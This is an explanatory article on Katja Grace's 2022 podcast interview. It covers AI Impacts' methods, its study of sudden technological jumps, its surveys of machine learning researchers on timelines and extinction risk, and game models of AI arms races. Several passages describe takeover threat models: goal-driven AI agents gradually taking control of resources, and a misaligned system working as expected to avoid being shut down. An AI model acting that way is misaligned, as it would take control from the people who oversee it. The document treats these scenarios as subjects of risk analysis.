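# Katja Grace on The Inside View (2022): AI Impacts' methods, its expert surveys and the case for slowing AI

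## The interview and how AI Impacts does research

Katja Grace leads AI Impacts, a small research group that collects evidence on questions about the future of artificial intelligence (AI). In September 2022 she spoke for 101 minutes with Michaël Trazzi on his podcast, The Inside View. TYPE III AUDIO's *Katja Grace*, a listing of her podcast appearances, dates the episode to 16 September. They discussed whether people who fear AI should try to slow it down, what machine learning researchers had told Grace in a new survey, and how to estimate the danger.

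Much of that danger depends on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. Some researchers fear that if AI systems outperform people at everything and have aims that differ from human ones, they would gradually gain control of resources and decisions. People could then die out because none of the systems' aims required keeping them alive.

Grace illustrated this for Wiblin and Harris (2018) in *How well can we actually predict the future?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. In her scenario, a coal company builds AI agents that care about mining coal and understand human values well enough to do nothing terrible for ten years or so. The agents are better than people in every way, so in the long run they gain control and turn the world toward coal. She compared humanity's position with that of the chimp-like species that came before it, which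 might have killed a particular human but soon lost control of events.

### The occasion and the bet

At the time of the interview, Grace had just published the results of her 2022 survey and was preparing a reply to a post by the blogger Scott Alexander on whether to slow AI progress. The conversation opens with the reply and her doubt that AI development is an arms race. It then moves to the survey and ends with other considerations for estimating risk.

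In that last part Grace put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 7%. Her main source of optimism was that the people most worried about AI might be wrong, and that advanced AI might fail to end the world for the same mundane reasons that other things fail to. She also distinguished two developments. One is a large amount of new cognitive labour. Until now each person has had roughly one brain's worth, but a single company could end up with most of the new labour. The other is the arrival of new agents with their own goals. She thought the risk was greatest if those agents get the new labour.

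Grace made her full case for slowing AI in the essay "Let's think about slowing down AI", which AI Impacts published on 22 December 2022. She thanks Trazzi in the essay. It came out three months after the interview, so it is the better guide to her considered view.

Grace also recalls betting Trazzi during the recording, her $1,000 against his $100, that AI would not make blogging far more efficient within two years. If *p* is her chance of winning, she breaks even when 100*p* = 1,000(1 − *p*), so the bet made sense only if she was more than about 91% sure. She admitted soon afterwards that she had forgotten the exact terms. The two years ran out in September 2024, and neither of them appears to have announced a winner. Chatbots could draft a post in seconds by then, but Grace blogs to find out what she thinks, and drafting is only part of that work.

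### From large questions to small ones

Grace came to AI forecasting from outside computer science. She earned a science degree at the Australian National University, with a thesis on anthropic reasoning (what one can infer from one's own existence), and left a philosophy doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University to work on forecasting. In 2018 AI Impacts was about three years old and had two full-time posts, plus contractors. Pillay (2024) calls her a co-founder of AI Impacts in *Katja Grace*, a profile for TIME.

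She described the group's method most fully in the 2018 interview and in *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (Filan, 2021), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. The group starts from a large question whose answer would change what people do, such as whether there will be a fast intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at a runaway pace. If there will be, people must prepare in advance for anything they want to happen afterwards, whereas gradual progress would let them adapt along the way.

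Questions of that size are hard to answer directly, so the researchers divide them repeatedly until they reach something a person can look up or measure. In 2018 the result was a long hierarchical list. Under the question of when advanced AI will arrive, the branches included asking experts, estimating trends in hardware and software and combining them, and extrapolating what AI systems can do overall. Projects far down the list included estimating how much computing hardware matches a human brain. One colleague was working out how intelligent pigeons are, but when Wiblin asked, Grace could not remember which larger question that work was meant to help answer.

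The staff kept a spreadsheet of all their project ideas and chose from it. In the last serious round before the 2021 interview, each person scored the ideas by instinct for usefulness and for how well the group could carry them out. They then debated the ideas on which their scores differed. Grace told Filan that a small question's importance depended on how much its answer might change their considered view of a large one.

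AI Impacts publishes its answers on public pages, each with the conclusion at the top and the support underneath. Grace prefers projects that add a fact, because a reader who does not trust her overall judgement can still use the fact. Using such answers to address the large question is harder. She conceded that data on cotton gins are of little use to anyone who is not already putting serious time into the larger questions.

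### Measuring sudden jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in April 2020) best shows the method. It began from a dispute about whether AI will improve steadily or leap ahead without warning. The study instead examines how often any technology has leapt ahead of its own trend, a question that can be answered from historical evidence.

The unit of measurement is years of earlier progress. For a trend that rises in a straight line, the sum is:

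jump in years = (new value − last value) ÷ past progress per year − years since the last value

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, until a new machine takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. Because the elapsed time is subtracted, a technology that stands still for a century and then catches up with its trend counts as no jump.

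When growth is exponential, the calculation uses doublings instead of units. For example, *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the power of explosives, relative to the same weight of TNT, rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, or one doubling every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500, which is about eleven more doublings, or about 5,600 years of progress at the old pace. AI Impacts itself calculated roughly 7,000 years.

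The researchers noted every jump of at least ten years and counted those of a hundred years or more as large. One of them then judged which jumps clearly broke with a well-established trend, and they called those robust. Of 38 trends, 20 had a jump of at least ten years and 15 had a large one. Twelve trends, or 32%, had a jump that was both large and robust, and ten events accounted for all of these jumps.

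| Event | Year | Measure | Jump, in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern | 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
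| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing (military payload) | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of crossing (military payload) | About 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

Some famous inventions are missing from the list of large jumps in progress. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 amounted to perhaps 10 to 25 years of progress, and American cotton output was already climbing steeply before it. Penicillin produced no measurable sudden drop in deaths from syphilis. The printing press more clearly sped up growth than caused a sudden jump, with the number of books doubling every 43 years afterwards instead of every 104.

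Several jumps have an ordinary explanation. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but until 1919 none could cross the Atlantic without stopping, so their speed did not count toward the record for crossing it. Once their range was long enough, the record jumped to reflect years of gradual gains in speed. Grace points out that an observer following rocket speeds could have predicted the missile jump of 1957 in the same way.

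### What the jumps imply for AI

The results moved Grace toward thinking large jumps are "more common than I thought previously (though still not that common)". The 32% figure counts trends with a large, robust jump at any point in the period studied, but AI forecasters want to know whether one particular level, such as human-level ability, will arrive in the middle of a jump. The share of all progress that came through large, robust jumps is a better guide to that, and it averaged 14% across the trends.

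Filan suggested that nobody should expect a jump in a randomly chosen technology, but that a decent argument could make one believable. Grace broadly agreed, so the case for a jump in AI depends on the particular arguments about AI. The best known is that AI will help to build better AI, which will help to build better AI again. Grace answered that such loops already run through the economy, since people write software that helps them write software, and that a further argument is needed to show that this one will suddenly become much stronger. She accepted that a full intelligence explosion would be strange enough for the record of other technologies to be a poor guide to it. But for one to start suddenly, AI's usefulness to AI research would already have to jump from slight to great, and the historical record is relevant to that earlier jump.

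Grace did expect sudden jumps where people had developed an ability but not yet applied it. If programmers spent decades improving chess programs and someone then adapted one to a slightly different game, the best computer play in that game would go from nothing to excellent overnight.

There was little evidence from AI itself. Chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 showed no jump equal to even ten years of earlier progress. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, showed none either, although the trend before it covered only two years. A related AI Impacts project measured how long machines took to get from beginner level to that of the best humans. It took about 30 years in chess, 30 in Go and 21 in the video game StarCraft, which counts against the idea that AI passes quickly through the human range. Image recognition took only about three years, though Grace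 warned that human scores on that test depend on how bored people get looking at dogs. The project's results for these four tasks, three of them games, are limited evidence about general ability.

### Where the method is weak

AI Impacts gathered about ninety suggestions for trends, through a bounty, social media and even an image search for abrupt-looking graphs, and studied those that seemed likely to contain jumps. Because this selection was not random, it treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound. An independent check, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found "big" discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies and guessed that a third of those would pass as large and robust on closer study. That would be 4 in 50, or 8%, compared with AI Impacts' 32%.

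Two obscure cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each look like a jump of over a thousand years of progress, probably because records of earlier machines are missing. Grace expected many small errors in the collection, but would have been surprised if more than three events had to be added to or removed from the list of ten.

The choice of curve can matter more than the data. If ship sizes were growing exponentially, the Great Eastern was 400 years ahead of its time. But naval ships of the period fit a hyperbola better, a curve that climbs toward infinity at a fixed date, and by that curve the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead. A researcher had to decide which past trend it was sensible to extend.

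Even a perfect history of jumps would fall well short of a forecast about AI, because the number of jumps depends heavily on what one measures. Sixteen trends in single features of products, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. Nuclear weapons were a vast leap in explosive power by weight but no clear advance in explosive power per dollar. Anyone applying these figures to AI must first decide whether the relevant measure is a test score, economic value or power over events, and the study cannot settle that. AI Impacts addressed sudden AI progress more directly on a separate page that lists arguments for it and counterarguments. Filan observed that many people still believed in fast progress after that page appeared, and that nobody seemed to have written a response. Grace didn't know of one either. She thought some readers had changed their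 minds somewhat, but probably not by much overall.

### AI Impacts in 2025 and 2026

Grace still leads AI Impacts. Its blog published nothing from mid-December 2024 until 31 October 2025, when she posted AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the methods behind the expert survey, which she had by then run four times. In late November 2026 the group's homepage led with the results of the fourth round, held in 2024, and listed six blog posts newer than the FAQ. One of them, "AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys", names in its title the two developments she had described to Trazzi. Most of the group's work from before 2023 is now in a reference wiki. The survey has become its most prominent product, and was also the newest evidence Grace brought to the interview.

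## How the surveys of AI researchers work and what they found

AI Impacts surveyed published AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, asking nearly the same questions each time. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes the 2022 round, which Grace discussed with Trazzi, as a rerun of the 2016 survey.

In 2022 the team wrote to a random half of the people who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. The other half received a different survey. Grace told Trazzi that "maybe roughly 15%" of those invited had replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives the final figure as 17%, or 738 people.

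The main question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The team told respondents to ignore tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to judge what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. Respondents also had to assume that science continues without major disruption, so their dates don't account for the chance that a war or similar shock slows research.

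Half of the people asked this question, chosen at random, estimated how many years it would take for the probability of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The rest estimated the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. A separate, smaller group answered the same kinds of question about full automation of labour, the point when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

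### From three answers to one curve

Either way, each person supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fit a smooth rising curve to those three points (a cumulative gamma distribution), which gives that person's probability of HLMI by any year. They then average the heights of everyone's curves, year by year:

group's probability by year *t* = (sum of each person's probability by year *t*) ÷ number of people

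The group's 50% date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

Suppose respondent A gives chances of 10%, 50% and 90% by years 10, 20 and 40, and respondent B gives the same chances by years 20, 60 and 200. At year 20, A is at 50% and B at 10%, so the average is 30%. At year 40, A is at 90% and B is between 10% and 50%, so the average is at least 50%. The group's date, when the average reaches 50%, therefore falls between years 20 and 40. With straight lines between the points, it is about year 33, and moving B's 90% date from year 200 to year 2,000 would not change it. The mean of the two respondents' own 50% dates is later, at year 40.

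That last property is useful because some respondents give enormous numbers, and the 2023 team entered "never" as 100 million years. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data for AI Impacts and found that the plain mean of the answers to "how many years until a 50% chance of HLMI?" was 1,310 years, while the median was 20.

Adamczewski also criticised the gamma curve, which has only two adjustable numbers and so cannot usually pass through three points. One respondent thought a milestone 90% likely within 150 years, while the fitted curve put the probability at 99.98%. But when he used curves that pass through every point, the group average hardly changed.

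### The surveys side by side

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors invited | From NeurIPS and ICML | Half of those at NeurIPS and ICML | From six venues, including NeurIPS and ICML |
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | Over 15% | 17% | 15% |
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
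| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Grace first announced the 2022 results in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, which gave the HLMI date as 2059. Small changes to the code and data cleaning later moved it to 2060.

The forecast date for HLMI barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved thirteen years earlier in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT was released between the last two surveys. The 2023 survey drew on a wider pool of authors, but this does not explain the shift, because respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML and those who had not gave HLMI dates within about three months of each other. The date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, but the 2022 figure rested on only 202 answers. The 2023 date was 22 years earlier than the 2016 one.

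*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' summary of the 2024 round, describes the respondents' view of advanced AI in its full title as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

### One future, two dates

Jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, and full automation of labour should come no later than HLMI. Yet in 2023 the group's 50% date for full automation was 69 years later than its 50% date for HLMI, and the gap also exceeded sixty years in 2016 and 2022. The median answers from 2023, which Adamczewski reports before any curve-fitting, show the size of the gap.

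| What respondents supplied | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (labour) | 50% | 10% |

Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. Grace and her colleagues say they do not know why the answers differed. The order of the questions may be one reason. Before giving a date for full automation of labour, respondents had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last to go. Having a hard case in mind may have led them to give a later date. Also, only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues undisturbed.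 In their earlier preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or may have mistakenly forecast when employers would adopt the machines.

The 2023 forecasts for single jobs suggest that thinking about occupations in itself leads respondents to give later dates. On average, they expected the automation of surgeons and AI researchers to become feasible later than HLMI, even though both jobs are made of tasks. Asking about HLMI after the same occupation questions would show how much of the gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation of labor comes from question order.

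The table also shows a second effect of question framing. Respondents asked for the year by which HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving put it 20 years away, while those asked for the probability of HLMI within 20 years gave only 30%. After curve-fitting, the 50% date was 17 years away under the first framing and 34 under the second. The team weights the two equally, without evidence that either is more accurate. Even the longer estimate of 34 years is shorter than the 2022 survey's combined estimate of 37. The surveys are therefore better evidence that researchers' forecasts shortened than of any particular date for HLMI.

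Writers who quote a date from the surveys have mostly given only the earlier one. Adamczewski looked at 20 works that cite the 2024 preprint and found seven that quoted a date for HLMI or for full automation of labour. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. Grace had already described her own headline forecast in August 2022 as "biasedly not including data" from the labour question.

Adamczewski treats the two questions as versions of one and weights them equally. He also takes the median of the individual curves instead of the mean, though he has very low confidence in that choice. The result is a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Combining the questions stops readers from choosing whichever date they prefer, but it doesn't remove the disagreement among respondents. For 2048, the middle half of respondents ranged from a 1% chance to a 60% chance.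 For dates such as 2080, answers from people asked about occupations clustered near 0% and near 100%, so a date in the middle represents neither group. He recommends quoting the range from 2048 to 2103 and leaving out the midpoint.

### Risk and alignment

The team also asked respondents to suppose HLMI will exist and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median probability for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5% in each of the first three surveys, though the mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. Grace told Trazzi that many researchers who work on AI capabilities gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. In the published results, 48% of respondents gave it at least 10% in 2022, and 38% did in 2023.

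In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The median probability given to an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022.

Each respondent also received one of three questions that mention extinction directly, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists the results. The median chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5%, both with and without the added phrase "within the next 100 years". The median was 10% when the question specified that the catastrophe would result from humans being unable to control AI, even though this is only one way for AI to cause it and so cannot be more likely than all the ways together. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues had put a similar question, with some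 changes of wording, to authors from the same two conferences and found a median of 2%. The 5% figure is best read as a range from a few per cent to about ten.

Opinions on alignment changed more. The team showed respondents the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an AI system may entirely sacrifice something people value if its objective leaves that thing out, so that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Grace told Trazzi that between 2016 and 2022, the share who placed this among the most important problems in the field rose from 5% to 20%. The share who thought it much more valuable to work on today than other AI problems rose from 1% to 8%, and the share who thought it much harder rose from 9% to 26%.

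In 2023, the share of respondents giving the top rating fell back to 13% for importance and 21% for difficulty, but rose slightly to 9% for value. All three remained well above their 2016 levels. Support for giving AI safety research more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

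### Who replies

Five in six people did not answer, and those who fear AI may have been more likely to take part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) suggests how large such an effect can be. People who had chosen to attend a Harvard event gave a median answer of about 50% to a close variant of the extinction question. Different wording and two more years of AI progress may explain part of the difference from 5%.

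In her 2025 FAQ for AI Impacts, Grace answered the worry that researchers already concerned about AI were more likely to respond. Her team writes to every author it can find, offers $50, and describes the topic only as "the future of AI progress". A 15% response rate is ordinary for a survey sent to 20,000 people, and a larger survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues in 2025 got 4%. Her best evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment, so committed worriers cannot be producing that figure.

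Grace also calculated the largest effect that dropouts could have had on the median answer to the extinction question. If the 5% who left before the end of the 2023 survey and the further 5% who skipped that question were the least worried respondents, the true median would be the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still 5%. This defence is weaker for the 2022 survey, which she discussed with Trazzi, because only 73% of respondents finished it.

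The team compared 369 respondents with 589 people who had not replied. Industry researchers were 61% as common among those who replied as among those who did not, and authors with over 1,000 citations were also less likely to reply, but neither trait made much difference to opinions about risk. People in Asia replied a little less often. Respondents who had studied there expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others and gave a median probability of 10% for extinction or similar disempowerment, so a fuller response from Asia would probably have made the results more alarming.

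None of this reaches people who ignore the invitation because they think the subject is misguided. In 2024 the team let people who declined give a reason. Only twelve did, and two of them cited consequences they expected from this kind of research. Grace accepts that some bias remains, and suggests measuring it by paying a sample of people far more than $50.

### What a respondent means by 5%

Some critics suspect that people who write "5%" mean "very unlikely" and would accept a far smaller number. Karger and colleagues (2023) found that members of the public gave extinction risks almost a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning. Grace replies that someone who believed in a one-in-a-million chance, and felt they had to enter a whole number, would write 0% or 1%. She adds that respondents who have thought most about the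 subject give similar or somewhat higher figures. Her reply suggests that rounding is an unlikely explanation for the 5% answers. Only an experiment could show whether AI researchers would keep to 5% after seeing the same examples.

Grace concedes that the question's wording combines extinction with permanent loss of human power, and she sees some evidence that respondents put little of their probability on extinction itself. The data therefore don't support a headline such as "researchers see a 5% risk of extinction".

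### The forecasts against events

Grace does not claim that AI researchers are good forecasters, and she notes that their answers differ so widely that most must be far off. She defends the survey for two reasons that hold even if the forecast dates are wrong. She argues that every policy on AI rests on somebody's guess about the future, and that the survey refutes the common belief that nobody who works in AI is worried.

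The 2023 survey's questions on mathematics offer an early way to check its respondents' timelines. Respondents gave AI a 50% chance of routinely proving theorems fit for top journals within 22 years, or by about 2045, and a 50% chance of solving a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, or by about 2050. The forecast for journal-quality theorems barely changed from 2022, while the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved thirteen years earlier.

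On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that he had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The survey item requires AI to solve the problem "without more input from humans", but Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way, so the proof does not meet the item as written. Still, it came 24 years before the forecast date. For that date to be about right, going from guided to unguided work would have to take decades.

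This is one of 39 items, and mathematics may suit AI unusually well because a computer can check each step of a proof. HLMI also includes physical work, and the same respondents expected it to be 17 years before a machine could install the wiring in a new house. A large error about mathematics suggests that the HLMI date is too late, but doesn't show by how much.

Later forecasts of comparable milestones differ sharply. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens within the century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with a strong record of prediction, said 2047. The superforecasters' date matches the 2023 survey's date for HLMI, but their milestone leaves out most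 physical work, so the panel was more cautious than the researchers surveyed in 2023. The panel answered in April and May, months before the Riemann proof.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, gave much earlier dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). The group thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. It puts the chance that AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. The researchers surveyed in 2023 had put the chance of HLMI by 2027 at 10%. The group's main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, which nobody could have measured in 2023.

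## Whether AI development is an arms race

Grace's main point to Trazzi about arms races was that winning a race to build AI could destroy the winner, whereas winning an ordinary arms race does not. An ordinary arms race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by building weapons whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither built any. A misaligned AI system could kill its builders along with everyone else, so a country or company might have selfish reasons to hold back. Grace accepted that racing is sometimes the better choice in more complicated models, but thought that often it is not.

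### Three games

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) used three games to examine whether AI development is an arms race. In each game, two players decide whether to build. A player who builds loses 1 unit, and a player who builds alone also takes 10 units from the other. The plain arms race has only these payoffs. In the "suicide race", if either player builds, everything is destroyed and each player loses 10 units. In the "safety-or-suicide race", building has a 50% chance of causing that destruction.

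These are one game with three values of *p*, the probability that building destroys everything. A lone builder pays 1, then gains 10 with probability 1 − *p* or loses 10 with probability *p*:

lone builder's expected payoff = −1 + 10(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 9 − 20*p*

| Player | Rival | Player's expected payoff | Arms race (*p* = 0) | Safety-or-suicide race (*p* = 0.5) | Suicide race (*p* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
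| Builds | Holds back | 9 − 20*p* | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| Builds | Builds | −1 − 10*p* | −1 | −6 | −11 |
| Holds back | Builds | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Holds back | Holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In her essay, Grace worked out only the three numerical cases. The general formulas and thresholds here extend her rules. If the rival holds back, building is better when 9 − 20*p* is above 0, which means *p* is below 0.45. If the rival builds, building is better when −1 − 10*p* is above −10, which means *p* is below 0.9.

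- Below 0.45, building is better whatever the rival does, and the game is an arms race.
- Between 0.45 and 0.9, each player should copy the other.
- Above 0.9, holding back is better whatever the rival does.

Her 50% case lies in the middle range. Building alone yields −1, worse than the 0 from mutual restraint, but building when the other player builds yields −6, better than the −10 from holding back. Mutual building and mutual restraint are therefore both stable, and both players prefer mutual restraint.

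### Grace's estimate of the danger

Grace explained the doubts behind her 7% estimate of the danger more fully in a 2023 podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI and Whether the X-Risk Case Holds Up*. In her summary, the usual argument is that very capable AI systems will have goals, those goals will probably be bad, and the systems will be able to achieve them.

She questioned each step. An assistant can book appointments well without trying to maximise anything, and employers usually want staff who keep to their role. She was most hopeful about the systems' goals, because current systems learn subtle patterns from examples. Programs that generate human faces do not leave out the nose, so a system trained on human behaviour may not miss an essential human value. As for power, corporations already outdo individuals at many tasks and have their own aims, yet they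 have not destroyed humanity.

She also returned to her worry that new agents would get the new cognitive labour. She argued that the outcome depends on how much thinking goes towards each set of goals. People would have AI tools with no goals of their own, including some built to keep other systems in check. A misaligned system might also have to spend most of its effort on work that people wanted, because they would otherwise stop running it. She did not offer this as a permanent solution.

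She found none of these doubts decisive. The latest estimate she gave Hear This Idea, which she partly calculated and partly guessed, was 19%, and she thought it might have risen since. The pandemic had shown her how reluctant people are to take even small precautions such as wearing good masks. The gap between 7% and 19% suggests how rough both figures are.

### What 7% implies for the game

If *p* is 7%, a lone builder expects 7.6 units instead of 0, and a player facing a builder expects −1.7 from building and −10 from not building. These payoffs make the toy game an arms race, and it is still one at 19%. But *p* is the risk from building under these conditions, while Grace's 7% covers every way the future might go, including careful ones, so the risk from a hurried project could be higher.

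The result also depends on treating extinction as no worse than losing to the rival, since each costs 10 units. Grace warned that her numbers were invented, and that human extinction is not merely ten times as bad as paying for the research. If extinction costs *L* units instead of 10, a lone builder expects 9 − *p*(10 + *L*), and the first threshold becomes:

*p* = 9 ÷ (10 + *L*)

At a 7% risk, a side whose rival holds back does best to hold back too if *L* exceeds about 119 units, roughly twelve times the harm of losing to the rival. At a 19% risk, *L* only has to exceed about 37 units. Someone who thinks extinction is far worse than defeat can therefore reject the arms-race description even at Grace's lower estimate.

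*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher who credits Grace with the point, arrives at the same formula but leaves out the cost of building. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, mutual restraint becomes stable when the risk of doom reaches 10%. If doom is 99 times as bad, a 1% risk is enough. One reader objected that a leader who expects advanced AI to cure ageing may value winning very highly, which would raise the threshold.

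However, a larger *L* does not make restraint the best reply to a builder. If both players build, each expects −1 − *pL*, while a player who holds back against a builder expects −10(1 − *p*) − *pL*. The term *pL* appears in both payoffs because, in this game, holding back alone does not make the rival's AI any safer. It therefore cancels, and building remains the better reply until *p* reaches 0.9.

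### When safety work helps the rival

Grace dropped that assumption in a spreadsheet model. Each player divides its effort between safety and capabilities, and more work on capabilities raises its chance of being the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most or all of the mental work humans do. A player's total safety is its own safety work plus a fraction of the other's. The value of each result depends on who wins and whether the AI is aligned. In a second version, players choose a speed, and the amount of alignment work is fixed in advance.

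In one of her examples, the model favours full safety work even though the situation sounds like a clear case for racing. Unaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, plus a 7% chance of lock-in, in which someone uses the technology to give mediocre values lasting control of the future. The rival puts everything into capabilities. It also has a 5% chance of choosing something actively bad in a lock-in, and a 5% chance of spoiling the future even with aligned AGI. Moving from no safety work to full safety work cuts a player's chance of winning from 50% to zero, but half of that work also makes the rival's AGI safer.

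Grace does not give the payoffs in the essay, but a simplified calculation shows why. Suppose extinction is worth 0 and utopia 1. Lock-in is worth 0.05 or −0.05, as in her example. Suppose also that unaligned AGI brings utopia whenever it causes neither doom nor lock-in, and that the chance of alignment rises in proportion to safety work.

| Winner | Value if AGI is aligned | Value if AGI is unaligned |
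|---|---|---|
| Player | 1.000 | 0.864 |
| Rival | 0.948 | 0.863 |

If both sides race, each wins half the time, the AGI is unaligned, and the expected value is about 0.86. If the player does only safety work, the rival always wins, but its AGI has a 50% chance of being aligned, which raises the expected value to about 0.91.

The result depends on some of the player's safety work reaching the rival. Without that, full safety work only lets the rival win, and racing is slightly better. But on these figures, a transfer of about 0.2% would be enough to make safety work the better choice, because a rival's victory is almost as good as the player's own. The 50% transfer in Grace's example mostly affects how much the player gains.

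The assumption about how good the rival's victory would be is more fragile. With a 50% transfer, the choice depends on whether aligned AGI in the rival's hands (0.948) is better than unaligned AGI in the player's own (0.864). If the rival's chance of spoiling an aligned future were above about 13%, instead of 5%, racing would be better than full safety work. This supports Grace's claim that the answer is sensitive to many plausible numbers. She claimed no more than that, and thought her models were probably not very good.

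### What later models found

In most formal models from 2025 and 2026, an AI race is not necessarily a prisoner's dilemma. The models differ on whether restraint can be advantageous when a rival is already racing.

The closest to Grace's toy game comes from Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated path to AGI. Let *A* be the value of arriving first, *B* the value of arriving second, *c* the cost to each country if either accelerates, and *x* the chance that a cautious country still beats an accelerating one. Accelerating against a cautious rival then pays only if:

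(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

When this holds, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. A country whose rival accelerates bears *c* either way, so it does better to accelerate too, however large *c* is. Mutual acceleration is therefore always stable, but when *c* is larger, mutual caution is also stable. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), also for RAND, likewise found that adding cumulative existential risk to the model could create conditions for cooperation.

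Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, drew a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same cancellation. Disaster would harm the leader and the follower equally, so its size does not affect each player's decision to deploy first. Players may deploy even when they expect to lose by it, and a worse disaster widens the range of conditions in which this happens. But Tan compares deploying first only with letting the rival deploy, and treats the rival's acceleration as given, so the result applies to a race already under way and does not show that two cautious players would start one.

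In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that could develop superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly every economically relevant field. They find that pausing can be a state's best response even if the other state races. If a state wins by racing, there is a 15% chance of disaster, while a state that pauses to maximise safety may still win, and then wins safely. Pausing therefore lowers the total risk, so the cost of disaster counts in favour of pausing.

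For evenly matched states, a winner-takes-all prize and little technological uncertainty, their formulas give two thresholds. A state should join a rival's pause if the harm from losing control would be at least 1.6 times the value of a safe win. It should pause even if the rival keeps racing when that harm would be at least 8.9 times the value. The higher threshold relies on the pausing state still having an 18% chance of winning, which is optimistic if the rival is racing at full speed. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

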